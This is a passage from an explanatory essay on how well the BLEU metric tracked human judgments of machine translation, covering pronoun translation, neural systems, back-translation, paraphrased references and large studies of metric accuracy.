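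They blamed the disappointing results of the 2003 workshop on its methods. Och and colleagues had applied grammar only after the system had produced its candidates, had used parsers on faulty text that they were not designed for, and had set the weights with MERT, which handles large numbers of features poorly. The later success of grammar-based systems supports this diagnosis. These systems reached the top of a ranking based on BLEU, even though BLEU had missed an improvement in the experiment by Charniak and colleagues.

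### Context across sentences

The English sentence "It is red" becomes "Elle est rouge" in French if "it" is an apple and "Il est rouge" if it is a book. The noun that decides this is often in an earlier sentence. Statistical systems translated one sentence at a time, so they had to guess the pronoun's gender, and a wrong guess could make the reader think "it" referred to something else.

BLEU is badly suited to measuring how well a system uses context from other sentences. It compares each sentence with its own reference and does not measure whether neighbouring sentences fit together. Pronouns also make up a small share of the words. Suppose an English–French test set has 1,000 sentences of 25 tokens each, and the system gets a pronoun wrong in 50 of them. If a new component corrects all 50 to match the reference and changes nothing else, only about 0.2% of the tokens change.

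This adds 50 matching single words. Each pronoun also belongs to two pairs, but a pair matches only if the neighbouring word matches as well. If that happens as often as elsewhere in the output, which is 58 per cent of the time in this example, the corrections add 50 × 2 × 0.58 = 58 matching pairs. The same reasoning gives the figures for longer sequences:

| Length | Matches before | Matches added | Precision before | Precision after |
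|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 of 25,000 | 50 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 8,400 of 24,000 | 58 | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| 3 | 5,060 of 23,000 | 55 | 0.220 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 3,080 of 22,000 | 47 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

With no length penalty, BLEU rises about a quarter of a point, from 28.36 to 28.62. One sentence in twenty would no longer confuse the reader, but the system could gain as much by matching 50 more instances of "a" or "the". A real component would also introduce some mistakes. If it corrected 30 pronouns and made 20 correct ones wrong, the gain would be about 0.05 points.

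A careful significance test might still detect a gain of a quarter of a BLEU point if nothing else in the output changed. But adding a component to a statistical system usually meant retuning its weights, which changed the wording of many other sentences and could easily hide such a small gain.

Making a translation more consistent can even lower its BLEU score. If a system translates a legal term as "contract" in some sentences and "agreement" in others, and the reference always has "contract", then using "agreement" throughout helps the reader but matches the reference less often.

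Several groups worked on pronouns anyway. In *Modelling Pronominal Anaphora in Statistical Machine Translation*, Hardmeier and Federico (2010) examined by hand how a German–English system translated pronouns, then designed a model to take account of links between words. They also proposed an automatic score for pronouns. *Automatic Reference-Based Evaluation of Pronoun Translation* (2018) describes such scores as attempts to repeat BLEU's success in making significant progress possible in translation research generally. But pronouns are hard to score against a reference, because two languages often don't use them in the same places. A good translation may repeat the noun or rephrase the sentence so that it needs no pronoun.

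The methods were also weak. In 2010, Le Nagard and Koehn built an English–French system that identified the noun a pronoun referred to, then used the gender of that noun's French translation to choose the pronoun. According to *Document Level Aspects*, they found that existing programs for identifying the noun might not be good enough to produce significant gains. In 2015, a shared task tested several systems on pronouns in English–French translation. People checked the results, so BLEU can't be blamed for the fact that none of the entries did better than an ordinary phrase-based system.

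BLEU scores sometimes failed to reflect a small improvement. In 2013, researchers in Prague tested a new model for translating "it" into Czech. The model did not raise the BLEU score, but people who compared the translations judged the new model better than the old one in 8.5 per cent of the sentences containing "it".

Neural systems made it much easier to use context, because a network can read the previous sentences along with the current one. They also made possible a new kind of test, the contrastive test set, in which each example has a source text, a correct translation and a copy of that translation with one deliberate error, such as "il" in place of "elle". The network assigns a probability to each version, and the score is how often the correct one gets the higher probability. The score doesn't depend on matching the wording of a reference translation, and every example tests the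 problem being studied.

Müller, Rios and colleagues published a large test set of this kind in 2018, with 12,000 examples of "it" translated from English into German. They found that networks with access to earlier sentences had only moderately higher BLEU scores than ordinary ones but were far better at choosing the right pronoun. This is strong evidence that BLEU understated a real gain, but a network that prefers the correct version when a contrastive test presents both may still produce something else when it translates freely.

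Human judges can miss the same errors if they see only one sentence at a time. In 2018, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare human translations with the output of a Chinese–English system that Microsoft had described as equal to human translators. The translators showed no significant preference when they judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, but they significantly preferred the human versions when they judged whole documents. Replacing BLEU with human ratings of single sentences would therefore not have been enough to reveal the value of context.

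WMT began to show judges sentences in the context of their documents in 2019, and has since gone further. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers supplied whole documents, divided into passages of one or more paragraphs and often about 100 words long. Teams could translate a document all at once or in parts. Professional annotators then marked errors in the translations. With this method, a misleading pronoun counts as an error however few words it affects. The organisers also added information about document boundaries to the training texts they recommended. A lack of suitable data had been another obstacle for this research, because a system cannot learn to use earlier sentences if its training data doesn't show which sentences belong together.

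All three explanations apply to work on context. Early methods often failed even when people checked the pronouns, and researchers lacked the necessary tools and data. BLEU was also a poor measure of success, and remained so after the methods started to work.

### Evidence that researchers abandoned work

Callison-Burch and colleagues wrote of research "previously deemed unpromising by an inability to improve upon Bleu scores". The three papers they listed had all been published, two at leading conferences, although their main results were negative by BLEU. They didn't name a cancelled project or a rejected paper.

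The researchers involved also persisted. Carpuat and Wu kept working on word senses until they had a gain. Kevin Knight, who co-wrote the 2003 paper on parsing, also co-wrote the successful papers of 2006 and 2009. Even DARPA, which relied on BLEU-like scores, partly funded both Carpuat and Wu's 2007 work and the grammar-based system of 2009. Work on pronouns continued too, with its own workshops and shared tasks.

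However, these examples come from people who persisted, so we can learn little from them about anyone who didn't. There is some indirect evidence that researchers were discouraged. Within about a year of the Johns Hopkins results, other researchers were citing them as a sign that attempts to add richer linguistic features had generally had little success. In 2009, Chiang and colleagues still called the Johns Hopkins work "perhaps the best-known study" of new features. A student choosing a topic in 2005 could easily have concluded that grammar was unpromising, without knowing how much of the failure was due to slow models and unsuitable parsers.

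No researcher seems to have said publicly that they dropped a project on word meaning, grammar or context because BLEU didn't rise. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, since researchers rarely publish their reasons for dropping a project. Reviewers' requests for BLEU scores show that authors were under pressure to report the metric, but not that reviewers rejected good work for failing to improve it. If BLEU did cause researchers to abandon promising work, it most likely happened in research on context between about 2010 and 2018, when even a component that corrected every wrong pronoun might have raised BLEU by only a fraction of a point.

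## What BLEU registered and missed in the move to neural translation

Translation improved while researchers relied on BLEU, even if the metric discouraged some promising research. In *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) had people rate the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012. People rated the later systems higher, which suggests that five years of raising BLEU scores had also improved translation.

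### Human ratings from 2007 to 2012

WMT's yearly results couldn't show progress over time, because judges ranked each system only against others from the same year. Graham and colleagues therefore paid close to a thousand workers on Mechanical Turk to rate translations one at a time on a 100-point scale. For fluency the workers saw only the translation, and for adequacy they compared it with the reference. Each batch included deliberately damaged copies of some of its translations. The researchers threw out the ratings of anyone who didn't reliably score the damaged copies lower than the originals, which removed more than 40 per cent of the workers.

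The 2012 test was also harder than the 2007 one. To correct for this, the researchers had a single current system translate both tests, and added the difference between its two results:

gain = (best of 2012 − best of 2007) + (current system on 2007 test − current system on 2012 test)

For adequacy, the average gain is (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7), or 10.3 points. The same calculation works for BLEU:

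| Direction | Fluency | Adequacy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | +22.1 | +20.6 | +24.6 |
| English–Spanish | +12.4 | +11.8 | +15.7 |
| German–English | +9.6 | +14.3 | +14.5 |
| Spanish–English | +9.2 | +7.8 | +11.3 |
| English–French | +8.8 | +7.4 | +11.0 |
| French–English | +10.3 | +7.5 | +10.3 |
| English–German | 0.0 | +2.9 | +7.5 |
| Average | +10.4 | +10.3 | +13.5 |

Readers generally found more improvement in the languages where BLEU rose more. The gains in BLEU and adequacy have a correlation of 0.97, or 0.94 without the extreme case of Czech–English. The larger numbers in the last column don't mean that BLEU exaggerated the progress, because BLEU points and rating points are different units.

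More than half of the average gain on each measure, though, comes from the correction for test difficulty, which depends on one system. That system scored 52.3 BLEU on the 2007 Czech–English test and 25.0 on the 2012 test. Graham and colleagues suggested that the tests had become harder for some languages than for others. But the 2007 test had been public for years, and the system may have been trained on it, which would make the correction too large. Without the correction, the average rating still rose by 4.5 points for fluency and 2.0 for adequacy.

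English–German is the exception. BLEU rose by 7.5 points over five years, but readers saw no gain in fluency and only a small one in adequacy. We can't tell from the ratings whether researchers would have done better with another metric, but a new method soon made a dramatic difference for this pair.

### The first neural successes

In 2015 the International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) held a competition to translate TED talks. A neural system from Stanford won the English–German task by about five BLEU points. *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues, 2016) examined whether the translations were that much better.

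Bentivogli and colleagues used machine translations of 600 sentences, which five professional translators had corrected with as few changes as possible. Each translator corrected an equal share of every system's output. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn each machine translation into the closest of the five corrected versions. Because those versions came from machine output, the count penalized a system little for correct wording that differed from the official reference.

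| System | BLEU | Edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 31.1 | 16.2 |
| Standard phrase-based | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Phrase-based with grammar | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| Hierarchical phrase-based | 24.6 | 23.4 |

The neural system needed 26 per cent fewer edits than the best rival system. It also made at least 19 per cent fewer errors in word endings and at least 17 per cent fewer errors involving wrong, missing or extra words. It was strongest in word order, especially the position of German verbs.

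BLEU is fairly sensitive to improvements like these. One wrong ending can stop ten n-grams from matching the reference: the word itself, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four. German has many endings, so a system that handles them better gains matches throughout the text. The references may also have helped. TED's translators have to follow the structure and rhythm of the English captions, which gave them less freedom to rephrase than most translators have, so a good translation was more likely to resemble theirs.

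The neural system won with less parallel text than two of its three rivals and without the extra German text that all three had. But on sentences of more than 35 words, its quality dropped about twice as sharply as that of the other systems. In the same competition, Stanford's English–Vietnamese entry scored 26.4 on BLEU, below the organisers' baseline of 27.0, but it beat every other entry on TER, a metric that counts edits. Nobody judged those translations by hand, so we can't tell which metric was right.

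At WMT 2016, human judges rated neural systems significantly above phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions that had neural entries, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017). The exception was translation from Russian.

BLEU broadly agreed. The University of Edinburgh entered neural systems in eight directions, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16*, listed their positions by both measures:

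| Direction | Position by BLEU | Position by human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1 | 1 |
| English–German | 1 | 1 |
| English–Romanian | 2 | 1–2 |
| English–Russian | 1 | 2–5 |
| Czech–English | 1 | 1 |
| German–English | 1 | 1 |
| Romanian–English | 2 | 2 |
| Russian–English | 3 | 5 |

The positions aren't strictly comparable, since the human rankings also included anonymous online services, but they give no sign that BLEU ranked Edinburgh's systems too low. For the two Russian directions, BLEU ranked them higher than the judges did. In a separate trial with paid workers, a rule-based system from the company PROMT had the highest adequacy rating for English–Russian, so the system with the highest BLEU score was again not the one people found most accurate.

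The move to neural translation is some of the best evidence against the claim that BLEU locked the field into one method. Neural and phrase-based systems work very differently, and critics had warned in 2006 against using BLEU to compare such different systems. In most cases, the better method still received the higher BLEU score. One likely reason is that a neural network learns to reproduce human translations from the same kind of parallel text that phrase-based systems use, so its wording is closer to a typical reference translation than wording from a hand-written dictionary would be. The improvement was also large enough to outweigh considerable bias in the metric.

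### How much BLEU could understate a neural translation

A metric can identify the better of two systems and still misjudge how much better it is. Shterionov, Superbo and colleagues (2018), in *Human versus automatic quality evaluation of NMT and PBSMT*, argued that BLEU underestimated neural systems. They worked with KantanMT, a commercial service that builds translation systems for its customers. They trained neural and phrase-based statistical systems on the same parallel text to make the comparison fair, and limited neural training to four days because a business couldn't wait longer.

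Some researchers have argued that a phrase-based system can only use stored phrases of up to about seven words, while a neural system doesn't depend on stored phrases and often builds words from smaller pieces. The neural system's translations can therefore differ more from any particular reference.

One example is an English sentence saying that the ministry responsible for the economy and scientific policy must analyse all dossiers individually. The phrase-based translation into German got a BLEU score of 55.82 and the neural one got 3.21, but all three human evaluators preferred the neural translation.

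The phrase-based system scored well because ten consecutive words matched the reference: "von den Dienststellen des zuständigen Ministers für Wirtschaft und Wissenschaftspolitik" ("by the offices of the competent minister for the economy and science policy"). The word "offices" isn't in the English source, so the system had probably learned the whole expression from similar official documents. The neural system translated the English more directly and used different words from the reference for "ministry", "economy" and "scientific policy". It matched only "von", "für", "und", "zuständigen" and the full stop. Because no two consecutive words matched, its score would have been zero if the scoring program hadn't replaced the missing counts with small fractions.

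This gap of more than 50 points shows how badly BLEU can misjudge a single sentence, but it is little evidence of how BLEU performs on average. Shterionov and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their hypothesis, and BLEU was never reliable on single sentences. They also described an earlier comparison in which a phrase-based system beat two neural systems on automatic metrics, although human judges rated one of the neural systems equal to it for adequacy. BLEU could therefore understate the quality of neural translation across a whole test, but Edinburgh's 2016 results show that it didn't always do so.

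### Back-translation

BLEU had more trouble with a technique that made neural systems much better. Parallel text is scarce for many languages, whereas ordinary text in one language is plentiful. Back-translation turns the ordinary text into training data. For an English–German system, it works like this:

1. Researchers train a German–English system on the available parallel text.
2. That system translates millions of ordinary German sentences into English.
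3. The researchers pair each machine-made English sentence with its German original.
4. They train the English–German system on these pairs together with the real parallel text.

The machine-made English contains mistakes, but native speakers wrote the German. The final system learns to produce natural German from far more examples than parallel text alone would provide.

At first, BLEU registered large gains. Edinburgh's Czech–English score rose from 25.3 to 29.4 when Sennrich and colleagues added 2.5 million back-translated sentences, and reached 30.1 with 10 million. For Romanian–English, where they had only 600,000 sentence pairs of real parallel text, the score rose from 29.2 to 33.3.

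Researchers later noticed that these gains depended on the language in which the test sentences were originally written. Before 2019, WMT's English–German test sets combined sentences from English newspapers, which translators had put into German for the references, with sentences from German newspapers, which translators had put into English. For the sentences from German newspapers, the system's input was a human translation and the reference was the original German. Back-translation raised BLEU almost entirely on these sentences.

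This looked bad for back-translation, since most users want to translate text originally written in the source language. The technique might only have taught systems to handle translated input, which resembles the back-translated training text. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) tested that explanation by training systems with and without back-translation and having professional translators rate the output against the source sentence.

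The table gives the change that back-translation made. The researchers standardised the ratings, so that 1.0 equals one standard deviation of a rater's scores:

| Direction | Original source text: BLEU | Original source text: human rating | Translated source text: BLEU | Translated source text: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
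| English–Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

The translators preferred the systems with back-translation in all eight comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. In each translation direction, the gain in human ratings was larger on original source text, where BLEU fell or barely changed, than on translated source text, where BLEU rose by six to ten points.

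Edunov and colleagues also checked whether systems trained with back-translation had a special advantage with translated input. They asked translators to translate the existing references back into the source language, so that each reference could be paired with a translated version of its original source sentence. On this easier input, the English–German system's BLEU score rose from 33.7 to 39.7 without back-translation and from 32.3 to 39.2 with it. Both systems benefited about equally, so the input couldn't explain the large difference in BLEU.

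For test sentences whose input had itself been translated from English, the researchers had people translate that input back into English to create a second set of references. The systems' output stayed the same, so any change in BLEU came from the references. The Russian–English system with back-translation went from leading by 8.5 points against the original English to trailing by 5.7 against the new translations. For German–English, a lead of 5.7 points became a deficit of 2.4.

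The same problem affected public competitions. At WMT in 2018, Facebook's English–German system, which relied heavily on back-translation, came first with human judges but sixth by BLEU. Its BLEU score ranked tenth of 16 on sentences first written in English and first, by four points, on those first written in German. In 2019 another system that relied on large-scale back-translation came first with the judges and eighth by BLEU. Edunov and colleagues worked at Facebook and had an interest in defending such systems, but these human rankings came from WMT.

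Back-translation might easily have been one of the good ideas that researchers dropped because of BLEU. It survived partly because of what the test sets happened to contain. An even mixture of the two kinds of English–German sentence would have shown a gain of roughly three BLEU points, enough to convince most reviewers. In 2019, WMT adopted test sets with only original source text, which is closer to normal use. On those sets, researchers who relied on BLEU could have concluded that the technique did nothing.

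### Why references reward literal translations

Translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. Translators tend to follow the order of the source sentence, choose words close to the original, and simplify. Linguists call the result translationese, which can be accurate and grammatical but still sound slightly foreign.

A translation system that learns only from parallel text picks up many of the habits of translated text. When the references are also translations, sharing those habits raises its BLEU score. A system trained with back-translation may produce more natural text that matches the references less often.

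Edunov and colleagues looked for these habits by training a language model on each English–German system's output and measuring how well it predicted other German text. They used perplexity, which is lower when the prediction is better. On human translations into German, the two models did almost equally well, with perplexities of 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On original German, the gap was much larger, at 57.4 and 82.2. Back-translation had brought the output closer to natural German but not to the translated references, so BLEU could register little of the improvement. In a separate comparison of 100 English–German translations, native speakers found the version from the system trained with back-translation more fluent 50 times and the other system's version 33 times.

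Edunov and colleagues suggested reporting a language model's score alongside BLEU. If two systems have similar BLEU scores, the one whose output a language model predicts better is probably more fluent. This could help break ties, but a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would also score well. TER, METEOR and BERTScore (which compares words using a neural network's representations of their meaning) also failed to show the human preference. Switching metrics would not have solved the problem while the references stayed the same.

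### Paraphrased references

In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Freitag, Grangier and Caswell of Google kept BLEU and changed the references. They asked linguists to paraphrase WMT's German references. In a first trial with 100 sentences, the linguists made only small changes, which hardly affected the scores. The researchers then told them to change as much as they could without altering the meaning, using synonyms and a different sentence structure.

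One source sentence was the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German reference keeps that structure and says that the bells fall silent, since churches in Harlem have problems. A paraphrase says that the problems in Harlem's churches cause the bells to fall silent. Both are correct, but a system that translates the English phrase by phrase will match the ordinary reference much better.

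Paraphrasing the references raised the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between BLEU and human judgment from 0.72 to 0.79 for the 22 English–German systems from 2019. BLEU then ordered about 90 per cent of system pairs as the judges did, up from 86 per cent. For the 2018 systems, paraphrasing only the references translated from English raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.91.

The effect was clearest among the best systems of 2019, which are the hardest to rank:

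| System | Human score | BLEU, usual reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 43.6 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, first entry | 0.311 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft, second entry | 0.296 | 44.8 | 14.9 |
| MSRA | 0.214 | 46.0 | 14.2 |
| UCAM | 0.213 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 44.6 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 42.4 | 13.3 |

BLEU ranked the judges' favourite sixth of these seven systems with the usual reference, but with the paraphrased reference it matched the judges' ranking apart from two ties. Scores with the paraphrased reference are very low because few long word sequences match a paraphrase, but only the order matters for choosing a system.

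The matching n-grams explain part of the improvement. In Facebook's output, the most frequent four-token match with the usual references was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With the paraphrased references, the most frequent matches included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Matches like these show that a system has kept a piece of information, while a match on ", he said." mainly shows that it has kept the source's sentence structure.

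Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems chosen to expose the bias. One learned only from parallel text, one used back-translation, and one added a network that rewrote the output as more natural German. Human raters gave them 84.5, 87.8 and 86.1 out of 100. BLEU with the usual reference scored them 39.4, 37.9 and 34.6, putting the raters' lowest-scoring system first. With the paraphrased reference, the scores were 12.5, 12.9 and 12.7, which matches the raters' order. Gaps of 0.2 points don't prove much by themselves, but the change in ranking fits the larger results.

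Paraphrased references worked better than more accurate or more numerous ones. Raters found the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the original references, at 81.8 against 85.3, yet the paraphrases produced a better ranking. With all four reference sets at once, BLEU's correlation with the judges was 0.75, lower than with the single paraphrased set. BLEU's inventors had used several references to allow for different ways of translating a sentence, but translators may share habits, and a system that follows those habits still gets the most matches.

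Paraphrasing the reference translations also raised the correlations of chrF, METEOR, BERTScore and YiSi-1, a metric based on word meanings, with human ratings. The evidence covers only English–German, and linguists must rewrite the references for each new test set. Still, the result means critics sometimes blamed BLEU's formula for a fault in the data. Freitag and colleagues asked whether the same fault had led researchers to discard methods that improved translation. They named no discarded method and tested only methods that researchers had kept.

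### Early translation with large language models

People began to use large language models widely for translation around 2023. These models learn mostly from ordinary text, so they may well write more natural translations that match human references less often. BLEU would then rank them lower than human judges do, as it did with back-translation. The experiments of 2019 and 2020 make this likely but didn't test it. WMT's switch to original source text had increased this risk, because every reference in such a test is itself a translation.

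## How often BLEU picks the better system

Researchers studied many of the failures described so far because they already suspected BLEU of bias, so these cases can't show how common such failures are. If BLEU gives the worse system the higher score in one comparison out of a hundred, it probably did research little harm, but if it does so in one out of four, it could have misled people regularly.

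### Correlation and pairwise accuracy

Researchers check a metric in two main ways, both of which need a set of systems that people have rated. Correlation measures how closely the metric's scores and the human ratings follow a straight line. Pairwise accuracy is the share of all system pairs in which the metric gives a higher score to the system that people rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

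The two can give very different impressions of the same metric. Suppose four systems have these invented scores:

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 78 | 31 |
| C | 76 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 15 |

The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, compares each score with the average. If h is a system's human rating and b its BLEU score, then:

r = Σ(h − mean h)(b − mean b) / √(Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(b − mean b)²)

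r = 452 / √(1,091 × 194) = 0.98

The high correlation comes mostly from system D, which contributes 342 of the 452 in the numerator. D is so bad that the other three systems form a tight cluster far away from it, and two distant clusters always lie close to a straight line. Pairwise accuracy is only 50 per cent, because BLEU ranks the three pairs that include D correctly and the other three incorrectly. Without D, the correlation is −1 and the accuracy is zero, so a researcher using BLEU to choose between any two of A, B and C would pick the worse system.

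Pairwise accuracy penalizes misranking two nearly equal systems as much as misranking a good system and a bad one. Researchers therefore often calculate it only for pairs whose human ratings differ significantly.

### Reiter's review of 284 correlations

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) takes its approach from medicine. Drug trials often measure a substitute for what patients care about, such as the amount of virus in the blood instead of how long people live. Doctors trust the substitute only if earlier studies show that it predicts the real outcome. Reiter treated BLEU as such a substitute and searched the main archive of language-processing papers for studies that compared it with human evaluation. He found 284 correlations and sorted them on a scale based on the criteria of a German institute that assesses medical treatments. On this scale, a correlation of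 0.85 or more is high and one from 0.70 to 0.85 is medium. The institute gives little weight to anything lower.

Most of the correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high. They were poor for single translated texts and for programs that generate text from data. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU as its inventors had proposed, to help developers sort good ideas from bad ones, but not as a paper's main evidence that a new method works.

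One reason was how much the correlations varied between very similar tests. For ten years WMT compared BLEU with human rankings of systems that translated news between English and German:

| Year | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2008 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2009 | 0.41 | −0.43 |
| 2010 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 2011 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 2012 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2013 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
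| 2014 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 2016 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Only six of the 20 figures reach 0.70. In 2009, people tended to prefer the English–German systems with lower BLEU scores. WMT changed from rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014, so the later figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, nobody could have predicted from one year's result how well BLEU would do the next year.

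In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggested that strong rule-based systems may explain the low figures for most of the years up to 2012, since BLEU tends to score such systems too low. By 2016 few teams entered rule-based systems, and human judges, like BLEU, mostly ranked statistical systems above them. If this is right, BLEU's record improved partly because teams entered fewer of the systems it misjudged.

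Reiter also objected to the human evaluations. Paid workers or researchers had rated the texts in artificial settings, and no study had looked at real users. Only one paper compared the BLEU scores of whole systems with how well people performed a task using the output. The correlations were low or negative, though the paper was not about translation. Reiter suspected that companies offering online translation had run many tests on their users, and he hoped they would publish how well the results agreed with BLEU.

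### Outliers and small differences

Mathur and colleagues looked for systems like D in the results of WMT 2019. They measured how far each system's human score lay from the median, the middle score, and divided that distance by a typical distance:

typical distance = 1.483 × median of |score − median score|

They set aside any system more than 2.5 typical distances from the median. In the invented example, the median rating is 77 and the typical distance is about 3, so D lies more than 12 typical distances away, while A, B and C are all within about one. The method uses only human ratings, so it doesn't remove a system just because a metric scored it wrongly.

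For English–German, removing two outliers from 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.97 to 0.81. For English–Kazakh it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The outliers had also hidden differences between the leading English–German metrics, all of which scored at least 0.97 before the removal. Afterwards, chrF scored 0.88 and two metrics based on neural networks scored 0.92 and 0.93, all clearly better than BLEU.

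Outliers don't always inflate a metric's correlation with human judgments. Without them, BLEU's correlation hardly changed for Lithuanian–English and rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for Gujarati–English. In 2005, a single unusual system, a human-edited Arabic–English entry that judges preferred, also lowered BLEU's correlation.

The WMT organisers had noticed that correlations between metric and human scores often collapsed when they kept only the best four systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues found that correlations in such small groups are too erratic to show this. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four. Correlations were also unstable among weaker systems. Doddington found in 2002 that BLEU was poor at ranking professional translators. This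 may still apply to very good systems, but these data are not enough to tell.

The three researchers also compared 1,362 pairs of systems. They reported that most papers claimed gains of one or two BLEU points, and that a gap of this size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time. Among pairs three to five points apart, about a quarter were still of similar quality. "Similar" here means that the ratings didn't differ significantly, so a larger human evaluation would probably have found real differences in some of these pairs.

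BLEU also missed real differences between systems. In half the pairs where the difference in BLEU was not significant, people significantly preferred one of the systems. No minimum BLEU gain would therefore work well as a rule for accepting papers. To accept only real improvements, reviewers would have to require gains far larger than most papers reported, but to keep every good idea, they would have to accept almost any score.

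Using a second metric as a check would have helped only somewhat. Mathur and colleagues tested five metrics, and more than half of any one metric's errors were shared by all five.

### Microsoft's 3,344 comparisons

Microsoft's translation group ran a much larger test, reported in *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021). It used 2.3 million human ratings, which the company had collected since 2018 to check its own systems and compare them with competitors'. Annotators who knew both languages rated each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference translation. The ratings covered 101 languages, and all the systems were neural.

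The researchers calculated how often each metric preferred the same system as the annotators. The second column includes only pairs in which the human ratings differed significantly:

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 clearly different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% |
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% |

BLEU was therefore wrong about a quarter of the time overall, and in nearly 12 per cent of the cases with a clear human preference. We can infer from these figures that it agreed with the annotators in only about 60 per cent of the remaining pairs. That is not much better than guessing, but people couldn't reliably tell those systems apart either.

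In the 203 pairs where BLEU contradicted a clear human preference, the median difference between the two systems was 1.3 BLEU points. So in half of these mistakes, the difference was at least as large as the gains that many papers presented as progress. BLEU did much worse on transcripts of parliamentary discussions, where it picked the better system in 61.5 per cent of 78 clearly different pairs, compared with 93.6 per cent for COMET.

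Significance testing, which most papers of the time omitted, helped considerably. When Kocmi and colleagues kept only the pairs in which a bootstrap test found a significant difference in BLEU, the metric's accuracy rose from 74.6 to 83.4 per cent. But people clearly preferred one system in 27 per cent of the pairs that the test left undecided, so a researcher who followed it strictly would have missed many real improvements.

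### Did BLEU lead Microsoft to reject better systems?

Microsoft's developers mainly used BLEU to decide which new models to send for human evaluation, and they usually dropped models whose score fell. Kocmi and colleagues looked for the effect of this selection in their data by separating two kinds of comparison. The first was between two Microsoft models, where BLEU had helped select the newer one. The second was between a Microsoft model and another company's system, which BLEU had played no part in selecting.

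BLEU picked the better system in 90.7 per cent of the 246 comparisons with outside systems, and COMET did so in 98.4 per cent. In the 161 comparisons between Microsoft's own models, BLEU, which is usually among the weakest metrics, was the most accurate, with 99.4 per cent to COMET's 98.1. Kocmi and colleagues inferred that the cases BLEU would have got wrong were missing because developers had already rejected the models involved.

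This is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. BLEU beat COMET in the second group by only two pairs, 160 correct against 158. Nearly every metric did well there, perhaps because models that had passed the BLEU test were easy to tell from their predecessors. The paper's abstract presents the harm to Microsoft's decisions as established, but its main text calls the evidence indirect. To settle the question, someone would have to find the rejected models and have people rate them.

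Even so, Microsoft confirms in its own account that developers discarded models because of their BLEU scores. Since BLEU sometimes scores the better system lower, they very likely discarded some good ones, though nobody knows how many. The same kind of selection may also make BLEU look more accurate than it is in other tests. Researchers who entered WMT had generally used BLEU to develop their systems, so the good ideas they dropped because of low scores never reached the human judges.

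Kocmi and colleagues advised researchers to use COMET as their main metric, and to use chrF as a second metric and for languages that COMET doesn't cover. They also reviewed WMT's earlier tests of metrics and found no year in which BLEU had agreed with human judgment better than chrF. Researchers had therefore had evidence for years that chrF, which is just as simple to use as BLEU, was more accurate.

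### WMT's advice to stop using BLEU

Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022), the organisers of WMT's metrics task, put the advice "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of their report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*. They relied on Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which trained annotators, mostly professional translators, mark every error in a translation. A minor error usually carries a penalty of one point and a major error five. The annotators worked on English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English texts, including news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations.

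The organisers compared 20 metrics in 201 ways, varying the language, the type of text and the measure of agreement, and averaged each metric's rank. BLEU came 19th, last among the 13 metrics that used a reference translation. For the first time since 2008, nobody had submitted a new metric based purely on matching words or characters.

Three-eighths of the weight in this ranking came from scoring short passages one by one, a task BLEU was never meant for, but the order of the metrics was much the same when the organisers looked only at whole systems. Several of the organisers worked for Google, Unbabel or Microsoft, which had developed competing metrics, but Mathur and colleagues, who were university researchers, had reached the same conclusion two years earlier. The ranking is good evidence that better metrics existed, though it doesn't show how often BLEU was wrong.

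### How large a BLEU gap has to be

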